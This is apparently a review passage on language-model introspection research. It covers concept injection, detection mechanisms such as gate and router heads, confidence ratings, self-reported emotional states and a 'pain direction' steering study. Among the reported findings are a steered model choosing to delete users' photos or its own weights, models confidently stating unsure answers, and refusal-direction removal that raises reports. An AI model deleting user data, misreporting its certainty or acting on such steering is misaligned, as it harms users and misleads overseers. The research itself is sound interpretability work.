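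This second condition, which resembles Lindsey's requirement of a metacognitive representation, may be stricter than reference requires. A gauge that responded only to injections would still produce content-specific reports. The imaginary rule fails even a lower standard, because a prompt that produced long vectors would also trigger it.

### Eight models at chance

Ferrara reached a more negative result with eight open models of up to 15 billion parameters. In a test called Open-Weight Masked Introspection, Ferrara altered each model's activations while it processed questions from twelve standard benchmarks, and asked the model whether its computation had changed. Ferrara zeroed, scaled or overwrote activations instead of adding a concept as Lindsey did, so the model had no injected thought to notice or name.

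The models' reports distinguished altered runs from sham runs no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.5007 (0.5 is chance). This figure and the tight bound around it come from 11,216 pairs of trials on only two of the eight models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. The comparison of all eight, with 508 usable pairs, also found no overall difference from chance, but it had far less power to detect a modest ability in any one model.

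The table shows how often five of the models reported a change. The sham rates for phi-4 and Llama are approximate because they are calculated from the published AUROCs.

| Model | Sham (no change) | Targeted alteration | Random perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 0% | 4.2% |
| GLM-4-9B | 4.5% | 6.7% | 38.0% |
| phi-4 | about 32% | 29.5% | 58.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | about 54% | 50.0% | 71.1% |
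| Mistral-7B | 89.5% | 94.9% | 100% |

Qwen's answers were almost always no and Mistral's were almost always yes, so both scored near chance regardless of what information their activations contained. In seven of the eight models, random perturbations produced more reports than the targeted alteration. The exception was a DeepSeek model whose answers were mostly unreadable.

Ferrara infers that reports respond to disturbance rather than to the particular thing disturbed. The comparison between random and targeted changes is weaker than it looks, because the two did equal damage only in Qwen2.5-7B. In Mistral, the random perturbation did more damage. For the other six models, including phi-4, Ferrara matched only the size of the perturbation, so the random perturbation may simply have disturbed phi-4 more than the targeted alteration did.

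The last column also gives some evidence against the claim that these models can't report changes to their computation. GLM reported a change in 38% of trials with a random perturbation and 4.5% of sham trials, which would be an AUROC of about 0.67. The sample is small, since each model answered 24 questions four times in each condition, but a gap of 33 points is unlikely to be due to chance. At least one model therefore seems to have responded to an internal disturbance, though not to the alteration the test was designed to study.

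Two checks make the result for the targeted alteration informative. The fine-tuned version of Qwen mentioned earlier made no mistakes. Ferrara had trained it on 800 examples, half of them altered, and tested it on random directions it hadn't seen in training. A linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the activations directly, distinguished altered from sham runs with 95.8% accuracy in Qwen and 75.0% in Mistral. It made no errors on 48 test cases when it read later layers, so the signal was present shortly before the models answered.

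The probe learned from labelled examples, which the untrained models never received. Rubin and colleagues also found that a trace can exist in a network with random weights, which has no way of recognising it. The checks rule out a missing signal and a broken scoring procedure, but an untrained model might still do better if asked a different question.

### Less certain of everything

Qwen answered "no" on every trial, but its average stated confidence was 0.86 on sham trials and 0.62 on altered ones. Confidence distinguished the two kinds of trial with an AUROC of 0.647. Ferrara takes this as a sign that information about the alteration affects the confidence rating but not the answer. But the alteration may have made Qwen less sure of everything, and a confidence rating on an unrelated question would have shown whether it did.

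*Introspection or entropy* proposes this kind of explanation for concept injection. Entropy here means the spread of the model's probabilities over possible next words, which is high when the model is unsure. If we consider only the answers "yes" and "no", the probability of "yes" depends on the gap between their logits:

$$P(\text{yes}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-g}}, \qquad g = \text{logit}(\text{yes}) - \text{logit}(\text{no})$$

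Suppose an injection halves every such gap. On "Is the Earth flat?", the gap might go from −10 to −5, raising the probability of "yes" from 0.005% to 0.7%. On the question about an injected thought, it might go from −2 to −1, raising the probability from 12% to 27%. An experimenter who counted answers would see more reports of injected thoughts and almost no change in answers to the factual question, even though the injection halved both gaps.

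The post tests this on 14 open models, with 50 concepts injected at seven depths and five strengths. On average, injection moved the gap by about the same amount on the detection question as on factual questions, with a difference of 0.013 logits. But that difference varied widely between models, from +4.14 in a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen to −2.83 in a 32-billion-parameter one, so the average doesn't show that the two questions behave alike in any given model. The better evidence is that, across questions, injection moved gaps back towards zero, and moved them more when they started further from it.

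A general bias towards "yes" would also raise reports of injected thoughts. To separate this from a loss of certainty, the experimenter reversed the questions, asking whether this was a control trial and whether the Earth is round. Of these two explanations, only a loss of certainty should push the answer about the Earth towards "no". In several models, including a 235-billion-parameter Qwen, the factual answers moved towards "no". In a 123-billion-parameter Mistral, they moved towards "yes", while the answer to "Was this a control trial?" moved towards "no", as we would expect if the model had noticed the injection.

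Under the formula, shrinking a gap to zero can raise the probability of "yes" to at most 50%. This explanation can't account for Gemma reporting an injection 97% of the time when the concept was "trees", so something else must have favoured "yes" in that case.

In another test in the post, the experimenter injected either "oceans", for example, or an unrelated concept such as "masquerades", then asked whether the model detected a thought about oceans. None of the 14 models was significantly more inclined to say yes when the concepts matched, as we would expect if they were responding to anything unusual rather than to the specific concept. But the result seems to pool all depths and strengths, and Lindsey found that success depended heavily on the depth of the injection, so pooling could have hidden an effect at one depth.

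### Changing the words as the model writes

An experimenter can also disturb a model through its own output. Cetoli (2026), in *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, asked 19 open models simple factual questions. As each model wrote its answer, the benchmark replaced every "the" with an unrelated word, such as "scarf", and the model had to continue from the altered text. The benchmark tested each model on 10,100 combinations of question and substitute word.

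Cetoli measured surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token it produced. In all 19 models, average surprisal over the eight tokens after a substitution was higher than in the model's unaltered answer, by 0.06 to 0.54 nats (units of natural logarithm). The typical probability of a token was therefore 6% to 42% lower.

The visible reactions varied more. The share of answers remarking that a word was out of place ranged from 1% to 46% across the 19 models, as judged by a majority vote of three of them. Larger rises in surprisal didn't come with more frequent remarks. The largest rise was in gpt-oss-20B, which remarked on the odd word in 13% of its answers, while Qwen2.5-14B did so in 46% with a rise of only 0.18. No model stated that a word had been substituted in more than 1.3% of its answers, and the rate across all models was below 0.1%.

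When models did remark on the odd word, they usually gave an innocent reason. One Qwen model told the user the question contained a typo, another apologised for its own mistake, and Gemma 3 27B claimed it had been trying to be playful. These reports are content-specific in that they name the word that is out of place, but their explanations of how it got there are guesses.

The guesses were reasonable, however, because nobody had told the models that an experimenter might alter their words, and a typo is a much more common cause of a stray word. The benchmark also made the true explanation hard to write down, because any model trying to name the missing word "the" would have had that word replaced too. The near-zero rate therefore shows only that models rarely volunteer the right explanation, and they may still be able to recognise it.

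Even the few successes are doubtful. In one, a Qwen model listing the days of the week wrote that "hammock" should be replaced with "Sunday", which suggests a correction but doesn't state that anyone had made a substitution.

The rise in surprisal isn't evidence that the models detected tampering either, since unusual text makes the next words harder to predict no matter who wrote it. An experimenter could separate detection of tampering from a reaction to unusual text by putting the same odd words into a passage the user supplies and comparing the models' reactions.

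### Why some studies find detection and others don't

Model size can't account for the disagreement, because studies of the same model have reached different results. The forum post *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports no introspection in that model, while Lederman and Mahowald found a detection rate of up to 31.7% in it. The post's preferred explanation for Lindsey's results is that Anthropic's training gave Claude's assistant character an ability that Llama's lacks. That may partly explain Lindsey's results, but it can't explain why the two Llama studies disagree.

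Scoring probably explains some of the difference. The post used a strict criterion on sampled answers, whereas Lederman and Mahowald counted detection even when the model named the wrong concept. Their rate of correct names was at most 12.9%, even at the best layer. A strict test at a less favourable layer or strength could easily find nothing.

Three studies of Llama 3.1 8B reached different results. Singh and colleagues found that it could tell injections from ordinary trials, Hahami and colleagues attributed its apparent detections to a general shift towards answering "yes", and Ferrara found that it performed at chance. The same shift might explain Singh and colleagues' result, although they asked for a numbered option and varied the order, which makes a preference for "yes" a less likely explanation. They also searched for the layer and strength at which each model detected injections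 best. Ferrara altered the model without using a concept, tested only one layer and strength, and had only 56 usable pairs of trials.

In Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' experiment, injecting a concept raised the probability of a "yes" far more than injecting random noise did. If models respond mainly to patterns that resemble meaningful content, a test that zeroes or overwrites activations may entirely miss their ability to detect alterations. But GLM often reported random perturbations, which suggests that not every model responds mainly to such patterns.

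The prompt also has a large effect, as the document about introspection showed in the same experiment. Ferrara told models to act as careful introspection assistants and return their answers in a fixed data format, and always took the most probable wording. With that method, even the 39.9% probability of "yes" that Pearson-Vogel and colleagues reached with their document would produce "no" every time.

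How unreadable answers are counted can reverse the direction of a result. Ferrara originally dropped these trials, which gave a d-prime of 0.004 in the large test. Counting them as reports of no change gave −0.122, because altered models produced more unreadable answers. Both values were statistically significant, but neither is large enough to be useful.

Singh and colleagues couldn't run the three-way test on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, which did best in Lindsey's experiment, because researchers outside Anthropic can't access those models' activations.

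## Do separate parts of the network carry detection and identification?

Lederman and Mahowald tried to separate detection from identification by changing the text and the timing of the injection. Other researchers have looked inside the network for the components responsible for each ability and altered them while the model answered.

### A default "no"

Macar and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, injected 500 concepts into Gemma3-27B, which has 62 layers. The model detected the injection most often when they injected a concept in the middle layers. But its ability to name the concept when made to do so kept rising as they moved the injection towards the late layers.

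To find the components behind detection, they injected concepts at layer 37 and disabled parts of the later layers one at a time, replacing each part's output with its average from runs without an injection. Disabling the feed-forward network at layer 45 had the largest effect, reducing the detection rate from 39.0% to 24.2%. Disabling all the attention heads in a layer made little difference.

They then split the feed-forward networks' outputs into features, much as Lindsey and colleagues did for Claude 3.5 Haiku, and picked the 200 that pushed the answer most strongly towards "No". They call these features gates. In ordinary text, the most influential gate is active just before an emphatic "no", as in "I can't say no". In the injection experiment, it was most active when there was no injection, and its activity fell as injections got stronger.

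An injection therefore seems to produce a "yes" mainly by weakening a default "no". When the experimenters returned the gates to their uninjected values during an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. Copying the gates' values from injected runs into ordinary ones made the model report an injection in up to 25.1% of trials. The 200 features that most strongly promote "Yes" had no meaningful effect in either test, so the gates' effect doesn't come from simply altering 200 influential features.

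The gates respond to earlier features, which Macar and colleagues call evidence carriers. These are most common just after the injection layer and become more active as the injection gets stronger. Some match the concept, such as a feature for geological terms when the concept is "granite", while others respond to interjections and informal transitions. No small group of carriers is essential, but returning 441,000 of them to their uninjected values reduced detection from 38.6% to 13.8%. In six concepts the experimenters examined closely, removing the carriers' influence roughly doubled the activity of the main gate.

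The carriers differ between "granite" and "bread", but they act on a common set of gates, so it is hard to tell from a weakened "no" which concept weakened it. This would explain how a model can detect an injection without being able to name the concept, as Lederman and Mahowald found. It also helps explain why some concepts are easier to detect than others, since the main gate stayed more active for concepts that Gemma rarely detected.

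Detection does not seem to depend only on whether a concept vector points in a single direction that promotes "yes", which would be a simpler explanation. Macar and colleagues subtracted one concept vector from another and injected the difference, then injected its exact opposite. If only one direction mattered, at most one of the two injections could promote "yes". Both led to detection in 23.3% of pairs of concepts that Gemma detected well, compared with 3.2% of pairs that it detected poorly.

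### Naming without deciding to report

In the test described earlier, which Macar and colleagues call *forced identification*, they supplied Gemma's "yes" and had the model add the name. This measures whether the model can name the concept, separately from whether it would report an injection.

Returning the gates to their uninjected values reduced forced identification from 57.7% to 46.2%, a loss of about a fifth, while the model lost three-quarters of its detections. Doing the same to the evidence carriers reduced forced identification to 38.3%, a loss of about a third. The separation is therefore only partial. Detection and naming seem to share some of the early features, but the gates matter much more for detection than for naming.

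Forced identification doesn't show that the model recognises the concept as injected, because word promotion alone could produce the name. If so, the partial separation would be only between detection and word promotion.

Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues separated reporting from naming by making Gemma-3-27B more willing to report. They compared injected trials in which the model leaned towards "yes" with those in which it leaned towards "no", and subtracted the average activations at layer 45 to get a direction. They then added this direction under three prompts:

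- When the prompt asked about injections before asking about the image, the model had reported none. With the direction added, it reported 80% of them and named the right concept in 38.7% of trials.
- With their standard prompt, the direction mostly caused false alarms. The model reported injections in 83% of trials without one, and named things such as "apple" and "happiness".
- With a prompt adapted from Lindsey's, the direction raised reports to 39%, but the model correctly named an injected thought in only 2.7% of trials. In 49% of trials, it said that it saw the injected concept in the image.

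The same push towards "yes" can thus lead the model to give a correct name, a default guess or neither, depending on what else is available to it.

### Ability that ordinary prompts don't show

Gemma may detect more than its default answer of "no" suggests. Macar and colleagues suspected that safety training had taught the model to deny having thoughts, so they removed the direction associated with refusals. At a lower injection strength than usual, this raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%, but it also raised false alarms from 0% to 7.3%.

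They got a larger gain by training a *bias vector*, a fixed list of numbers added at layer 29 on every trial, whether or not there was an injection. They trained it on 400 concepts, using answers that named the injected concept or denied an injection, and tested it on 100 others. Detection rose by 74.7 percentage points and forced identification by 21.9. The share of trials in which the model reported an injection and named it correctly rose by 54.7 points. There were no false alarms on the new concepts.

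The bias vector was the same on every trial, so it carried no information about whether there was an injection or which concept it contained. The network must already have had that information and some means of putting it into words. A low score with an ordinary prompt therefore doesn't show that a model lacks the ability. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues revealed a similar hidden ability without any training by adding a document about introspection to their prompt. The bias vector improved detection more than naming, which suggests that it mainly made the model more ready to report, though naming also started higher and so had less room to improve.

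The improvement didn't extend to other kinds of self-report. Macar and colleagues tested whether the model's reasoning mentioned hints that had changed its answer. With the bias vector, the share of these hints it mentioned fell from 37.5% to 21.5% on one set of questions and from 44.6% to 19.4% on another. The model also became worse at recognising replies that someone else had written for it. Its answers were about half as long in these tests, so the vector may have taught it a brief, assertive style that suited mainly questions about injections.

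### Reporting a position

Word promotion is less of a problem if the model has to report *where* an injection occurred, since a "bread" vector would not obviously make the answer "6" more likely. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, gave models a numbered list of ten words, such as "assess" and "explore". They either injected a concept at one word, in one of the first few layers, or changed nothing. The model had to answer with the word's number or "none".

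They scored only the first token of the answer and took the allowed response with the highest score. The model therefore couldn't infer the position from anything it had already written, and nobody had to interpret its answer. Hahami and colleagues had earlier asked a model to pick one of ten sentences, but their task didn't allow "none". Including "none" lets the same question test both detection and localisation.

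Across six ways of labelling the list, Qwen3-4B named the right position in an average of 54% of injected trials, Llama 3.1 8B in 44% and Gemma 3 12B in 66%. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time. When there was no injection, the models correctly answered "none" in 89%, 63% and 88% of trials, respectively. The labels made a large difference. With digits in shuffled order, Llama wrongly named a position in most trials without an injection, answering "none" in only 13%.

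### Gate heads and router heads

The injection in this task is at an earlier word, so attention heads have to carry information about it to the end of the prompt, where the model forms its answer. Zou and colleagues first compared activations at that final position. In the middle layers, runs that would end in "none" began to differ from runs that would name a position. The injected position became easy to read from the activations only in later layers, with a sharp improvement at one layer.

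Zou and colleagues therefore searched the middle layers for attention heads that affect whether the model reports a position, using activation patching between injected and uninjected runs of the same prompt. An automated search chose 32 heads whose outputs, when copied from an injected run into an uninjected one, made the model most inclined to name a position. A second search chose 32 heads for the reverse change. They call both sets *gate heads*, and the two sets shared about half their heads. The gates that Macar and colleagues found are in feed-forward networks instead.

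On new trials, copying the gate heads' outputs from injected runs raised Gemma's position reports from 12% to 63%. Replacing the heads' outputs during an injection with those from uninjected runs raised its "none" answers from 24% to 81%. The other two models' responses shifted in the same directions, but by less.

To find heads that affect *which* position the model names, Zou and colleagues took runs with an injection and replaced one head's output at a time with its output from a run without the injection. Most replacements barely changed accuracy. The largest drops came from one head in Llama and two in each of the other models, all in the layer where the position became easy to read. Zou and colleagues call these *router heads*. After an injection, the router heads attended more to the token just after the injected word.

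When Zou and colleagues redirected this attention to the token after a different word, Qwen named that word's position in 63% of trials and Llama in 70%. Gemma did so in only 36% and still named the original position in 28%, so some of its information about position probably does not come through this attention.

Macar and colleagues, by contrast, found no single attention head that was critical for detection. The results are compatible because the tasks differ. Following Lindsey's procedure, Macar and colleagues kept injecting the concept while the model answered, so attention didn't have to carry it forward from an earlier word. They also examined heads individually or disabled one attention layer at a time, whereas Zou and colleagues changed 32 gate heads together.

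### The crossed intervention

Normally the gate heads and router heads respond to the same injection, so a correct answer can't show which of them supplied the position. Zou and colleagues separated their effects by combining outputs from different runs. For example, they might take a run with no injection, then copy in the gate heads' outputs from a run with an injection at word 2 and the router heads' outputs from a run with an injection at word 7. The model should then answer "2" if the gate heads determine the position and "7" if the router heads do.

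The table shows the results as percentages of all trials, averaged over the six ways of labelling the list.

| Model | Gate heads' position | Router heads' position | One of the other eight | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3 | 38 | 9 | 50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3 | 38 | 33 | 26 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 5 | 40 | 16 | 39 |

The models often answered "none". When they named a position, it was the router heads' position in 76% of cases for Qwen, 51% for Llama and 66% for Gemma, and the gate heads' position in only 4% to 8%. Llama named the gate heads' position no more often than an average position unrelated to either injection. Qwen and Gemma named it about two and a half times as often as that, so their gate heads may carry a little information about location.

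Other combinations show that the router heads have much less influence than the gate heads on *whether* the model reports a position. Copying only the router heads' outputs into an uninjected run changed the share of position reports from 11% to 14% in Qwen, from 37% to 43% in Llama and from 12% to 10% in Gemma. Copying only the gate heads' outputs raised the shares to 36%, 68% and 43%, even though there was no injection for the router heads to locate.

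The separation isn't complete, since adding the router heads' outputs to the gate heads' raised Gemma's position reports from 43% to 62%. The search for gate heads, which turn reports on, also favoured finding a separation. Zou and colleagues fixed the router heads' attention on the correct position during the search, which selected for heads that encourage a report rather than choose its position. The network may contain other heads that do both.

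Even so, the crossed intervention shows that one signal can set a specific part of a report while another largely controls whether the model reports anything. In an ordinary trial, both signals come from the same injection. If an experimenter moves the injection from word 2 to word 7, the answer changes from "2" to "7", as expected of a content-specific report. But the answer "7" can also appear when the signal to report came from word 2.

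A model that reviews code could work similarly. An outdated library might trigger the "unsafe" verdict while a separate process picks out the most suspicious line. Moving a dangerous query from line 12 to line 30 would then change the line the model names, even though the library caused the verdict. To detect this, an engineer would have to check both whether moving the query changes the line number and whether removing it changes the verdict.

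### Positions and meanings

A position is much simpler than a meaning. To answer "7", a model has to find where something changed, but it doesn't need to identify the change as being about bread. Location is also easy to recover from activations, and Rubin and colleagues did so even with untrained networks. When Hahami and colleagues injected a concept into one of five sentences at layer 2 of a Llama model, all 32 attention heads in the next layer increased their attention most to that sentence.

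A crossed intervention on meaning would combine the signal to report from an injection of "bread" with the signal for the name from an injection of "ocean". The model would then choose a concept from a shuffled, numbered list, which would reduce the effect of word promotion. If different components set the name and the decision to report, the model should choose "ocean". Nobody has yet identified a small set of components that carry the name the way the router heads carry the position, so the experiment would first have to find them.

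The accuracy figures are also higher than they would be for ordinary concepts. Zou and colleagues chose the layer and strength that worked best for each model, then searched its vocabulary for concepts and kept the 300 it located most accurately. They tested on a separate third of these. With ordered digits as labels, accuracy on a comparison group of poorly located concepts, which had also passed a first round of screening, was only 2% in Qwen, 21% in Llama and 18% in Gemma.

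The difference between concepts depends more on how strongly the gate heads respond to an injection than on how large a change it makes. For the accurately located concepts, the leading change in the signals that guide the gate heads' attention was 1.08 to 1.22 times as large as for the comparison group. The heads' response to that change was a further 1.2 to 1.8 times as strong, because the change was better aligned with the pattern they respond to.

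With random directions of the same size as the concept vectors, the models named the right position in 0.8%, 6.7% and 0% of trials, and named any position about as rarely as when nothing was injected. Zou and colleagues conclude that the mechanism responds to what the experimenter injected, not merely to a change. But they compared carefully selected concepts with unselected random directions, and in Qwen the poorly located concepts did hardly better than random directions. Ferrara's objection to random controls of equal size also applies.

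Models can sometimes locate random directions. Half of the injections in the experiment by Rubin and colleagues were random, and OLMo 3 32B identified the right sentence 89.6% of the time. It must therefore have located at least 79% of the random directions, even if it made no mistakes on the concept injections. Those injections covered whole sentences, and the model couldn't answer "none". In the experiment by Zou and colleagues, random directions may therefore have left information about their position without triggering a report. Removing "none" from the allowed answers would show whether they had.

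## Do ratings of a named state measure that state?

Assessments of language models often include the models' numerical ratings of their own internal states. Developers ask models how confident they are so that people know which answers to check. Anthropic has its models rate their own sentiment in automated interviews and cites these ratings in its welfare assessments, including the one for Claude Mythos 5.1. A developer might compare a model's ratings before and after a change in training to find out whether the change left the model worse off.

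A rating measures the state it names only if it changes with that state and stays the same when only other things change. To test this, researchers need a measure of the state that doesn't come from the model's own words, usually a probe on its activations. In these experiments, "happiness" means a pattern of activations or a number in the output, so the results don't settle whether models feel anything.

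### Confidence

Confidence is the easiest state to check, because an experimenter can compare it with whether the answer was right. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models' stated confidence is systematically uninformative, and that the spread of a model's word probabilities in a single run separates right answers from wrong ones substantially better. The paper cites Miao and Ungar (2026), who found that the signals for stated confidence and calibration (how well confidence matches the real chance of being right) lie at right angles in the residual stream.

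A rating can predict correctness poorly and still depend on something inside the model. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) found that models evaluate an answer while producing it, store the evaluation at the first position after the answer, and retrieve it when asked for a number. The stored evaluation explained a substantial part of the variation in ratings that word probabilities did not. It also seems to affect behaviour. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), the stated confidence of four models helped predict when they would decline to answer, even after controlling for a confidence score based on their output probabilities.

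The number may therefore refer to the model's own evaluation of its answer, which can be wrong, so it isn't enough for a user deciding whether to trust the answer. Anthropic found the opposite problem in Claude Opus 5, which in a surprising number of cases confidently stated an answer it was unsure of.

### Before and after the question

Martorell and Bianchi tested ratings of four other states in eight Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The states were wellbeing (sad to happy), interest (bored to interested), focus (distracted to focused) and impulsivity (planning to impulsive). Each model had 100 ten-turn conversations with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which played the user. After every response, they asked the model for a rating from 0 to 9, for example of how happy it was. They left the question and answer out of the rest of the conversation, so no rating could affect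 a later turn.

Instead of taking the model's most likely digit, they averaged all ten digits, weighted by their probabilities:

$$r = \sum_{d=0}^{9} d\,P(d)$$

A model equally likely to answer 6 or 7 would get a rating of 6.5. This makes small shifts visible even when the most likely digit stays the same.

They built a probe for each state from the difference in average activations under two opposite instructions. For happiness, for example, they subtracted the average under an instruction to be sad from the average under an instruction to be happy. To check the probes, they steered the models in both directions along each probe and had another model pick which of two responses was happier, more focused, and so on. It picked correctly 63% to 97% of the time, depending on the model and state.

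The experimenters applied the probe to the model's response before the question, and again as the model began to answer. The earlier reading had a significant positive relationship with the rating in 13 of the 32 combinations of model and state, and in those 13 it explained an average of 2.0% of the variance in the ratings. The later reading had a significant positive relationship with the rating in 19 combinations, where it explained an average of 13.6%. Both averages leave out the combinations without a significant positive relationship, so they overstate how well ratings follow the probes overall.

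Over the ten turns, average ratings of wellbeing, interest and focus rose, while the probe scores for all three fell.

The two measurements also differ in position, since one covers a whole response and the other a single token. To check whether this mattered, Martorell and Bianchi applied the probe to the first token of the model's next ordinary response. The relationship there was as weak as before the question, so the question, rather than the position, explains the difference. The question moved the probe score by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, but a question about the length of the previous response moved it just as much, so the shift isn't specific to questions about feelings.

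The rating question also changed which turns had high scores relative to the others. Scores at the start of consecutive responses had a median correlation of 0.50, which fell to 0.12 when one of the two responses followed the rating question. Moving every score by the same amount would not have lowered the correlation.

The probe and the rating may match more closely after the question for two reasons. The model may form a new state in response to the question and then report it. Or the activations may already be preparing the digit at that point, so that the probe picks up the rating itself, a possibility that Martorell and Bianchi acknowledge. In that case, the two would agree even if the rating didn't measure any state. Models could in principle base their ratings on the earlier state, as they seem to do for confidence, but Martorell and Bianchi found no strong evidence that they did.

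### Specific to the state, and to the subject

After the question, a rating was most strongly related to its own state's probe in only 9 of the 32 combinations, and choosing among the four probes at random would give 8. The ratings were still somewhat specific, because they were more strongly related to their own probes than when the experimenters shuffled the probes' labels. Wellbeing had the best result, with the rating most strongly related to its own probe in five of the eight models. But in Llama 3.1 8B, the wellbeing rating was far more strongly related to the interest probe (0.77) than to its own (0.10).

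Overlap between the probes explains little of this. The ratings for different states tended to rise and fall together, with an average correlation of 0.23, while the probe scores did not. The ratings must therefore share an influence that the probed states don't. For example, a model may generally give higher numbers at some points in a conversation, which would raise its ratings of both its impulsivity and its happiness.

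To test whether ratings are specific to the subject, Martorell and Bianchi also asked the models how the user and "the assistant" seemed. The models' ratings of themselves were related only slightly more strongly to their ratings of the assistant (0.31 to 0.44) than to their ratings of the user (0.27 to 0.38). For focus, the relationship with ratings of the user was stronger. A model that judged only the tone of the conversation would produce much the same pattern, though some agreement is reasonable because a cheerful conversation could make both parties seem cheerful.

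Steering the model by adding the probe's direction while asking the question nevertheless changed the rating as expected in 25 of the 32 combinations. Reversing the direction of steering shifted average ratings by 0.9 to 2.1 points, depending on the state. This shows that the direction can affect the rating, but not that natural changes along it account for much of the rating, which may also depend on many other things. Apart from control runs with random directions in two small models, the experimenters steered only along the state they were asking about. Steering along interest while asking about happiness would test more directly whether the ratings are specific to the named state.

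Larger models distinguished better between themselves and the user, but their ratings didn't follow the probe for the named state any more closely. The largest model had 27 billion parameters, so frontier models could differ. The probes may also measure the emotion a response expresses rather than an internal state. Even if they do, a happiness rating that barely follows the mood of the model's last response is weak evidence about the model's happiness.

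### A tool that promises relief

A rating can also change when nothing relevant to it has changed. Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, had four models submit data to a system that rejected every attempt with a new requirement. With every action, the model had to describe its state and rate its distress from 1 ("at ease") to 7 ("maximum distress").

The models could also use a tool described as resetting their internal state and recommended for "elevated processing strain". It only returned a message that the system was back to baseline. In a control condition, they had a tool that reported that all services were running normally. Szeider compared the rating a model gave when it used either tool with its rating on its next action.

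Distress ratings fell by an average of 1.17 points after models used the relief tool. In one example, Claude Opus 4.5 went from "frustrated" (rated 5) to "cautiously optimistic" (rated 3). No run completed the task. The table gives the average change for each model, including one version in which only the tool's description used the original relief wording and one in which only its reply did.

| Model | Relief tool | Neutral tool | Relief wording in description only | Relief wording in reply only |
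|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | −0.38 | −0.08 | −0.49 | 0.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −1.48 | 0.00 | −1.14 | −0.90 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −1.52 | −0.30 | −1.65 | −1.61 |
| Grok 4 | −1.38 | −0.57 | −1.59 | −0.63 |

The models chose when to use the tools. If they used the relief tool when their ratings peaked, the ratings would probably have fallen anyway. The neutral tool is only a partial control for this, because the models may have used it when their ratings were lower, and Opus used it only 10 times and Gemini only 11. Making the models use each tool at random times would solve the problem.

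Szeider concludes that the description matters more than the reply. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because both partial versions still included the statement that the model's processing state had been reset. In Gemini, the two versions had almost the same effect.

Szeider offers two interpretations. The models may have written what fitted the description of a relief tool, in which case the reports are false. Or the description may have changed an internal state that the models then reported correctly, much as a sugar pill can reduce a patient's pain. In that case, the reports could be faithful even though the task hadn't changed, because a rating of ease or distress needn't follow progress on the task.

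There is some evidence that wording can change what probes measure. According to *fable and mythos model welfare*, a commentary on Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos 5, emotion probes showed more joy and tranquillity and less sadness and fear when the interviewer's question began with an introduction from the company's welfare team. This doesn't show that the relief tool had a similar effect. An experimenter could test that by running Szeider's task on an open model and applying a probe before each rating. If the reports are true, the probe should register the change, and larger changes should come with larger drops in the rating.

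Another condition in Szeider's experiment counts against the second interpretation for Grok and Gemini. Szeider told the models that their ratings should reflect only whether submissions were succeeding, and that words such as "strain" in the relief tool's description were cosmetic. Using the tool therefore gave them no reason to change their ratings. Grok's ratings still fell by 1.12 points and Gemini's by an estimated 2.41, or 1.71 if every use of the tool counts equally. Szeider didn't test a neutral tool with the same instruction, so part of the fall may have come from using any tool at all. Opus never used the relief tool in this condition, and GPT-5.1 used it too rarely to tell.

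Whichever interpretation is right, an operator couldn't use these ratings to judge how the task was going.

### A pain direction that changes choices

Experimenters can induce an emotional state by changing a model's internal activations, then compare the effect on behaviour with the effect on reports. In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) looked for a direction that represents pain in 25 open models. They counted physical injury, grief, humiliation and repeated failure as pain. They took the average activation for sentences about pain and subtracted the average for sentences about fear, other negative emotions, bad events, harmless sensations and neutral matters. They also removed the components that varied most among the comparison sentences.

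These subtractions matter because pain shares a lot with other negative states. With them, the pain direction had a cosine of only 0.21 with a direction for negative emotion. Building both directions by comparison with neutral sentences instead raised the cosine to 0.77.

They then steered a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that they had fine-tuned to stop denying that it has feelings, and had it choose between two buttons. The steering vectors were all the same length. The table shows how often the model chose the first option in each row.

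| Choice | No steering | Random | Fear | Sadness | Pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the user's photos, or do nothing | 0% | 13% | 3% | 59% | 75% |
| Delete the user's photos, or turn on a lamp | 0% | 8% | 7% | 10% | 83% |
| Delete its own weights, or turn on a lamp | 1% | 15% | 15% | 36% | 88% |
| Send a false answer, or an accurate one | 0% | 2% | 1% | 0% | 0% |

The pain direction therefore had a different effect from the sadness direction, at least when the alternative was a harmless action. It didn't damage the model's factual knowledge, since accuracy on factual questions stayed at about 69%.

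But escaping pain doesn't explain the model's choices. When one button offered relief with no drawback and the other did nothing, the steered model chose relief 56% of the time, compared with 86% without steering. Tagliabue and colleagues also asked the model which button was better to press and which was worse. On 52% of prompts, the steered model named the harmful button in answer to both questions, so choosing that button may not express a preference for harm. Without steering, the model never chose the harmful button in 140 conversations where the user insulted or manipulated it, even though such conversations raise activity along the pain direction.

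### Reports of the same direction

A follow-up study, *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (Ferrara, November 2026), tested whether models can report this direction. Ferrara injected a direction for pain, sadness or fear, or a random direction, while models answered neutral questions. The models were Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 2.5 32B, plus versions of both Qwen models with the fine-tuning that removes denials of feeling. In a new turn, the model had to say whether anything had changed and choose between pain, sadness, fear, a non-emotional push and nothing.

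To control for what a model could infer from its own altered text, Ferrara also asked the question after the same text without the injection.

The models almost never named the injected pain. Ferrara tested 36 combinations of model, wording and strength in the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, and only one produced any correct reports of pain. In that one, Llama named pain in 4 of 120 trials with the injection and in 3 of 120 from the text alone. The larger Qwen model named it in none of 2,880 trials. Yet a probe at the point where the models formed their reports distinguished pain from sadness with 98% to 100% accuracy, compared with 58% to 77% from the text alone. As a positive control, Ferrara trained models to report the injected state, and they did so correctly on every new task.

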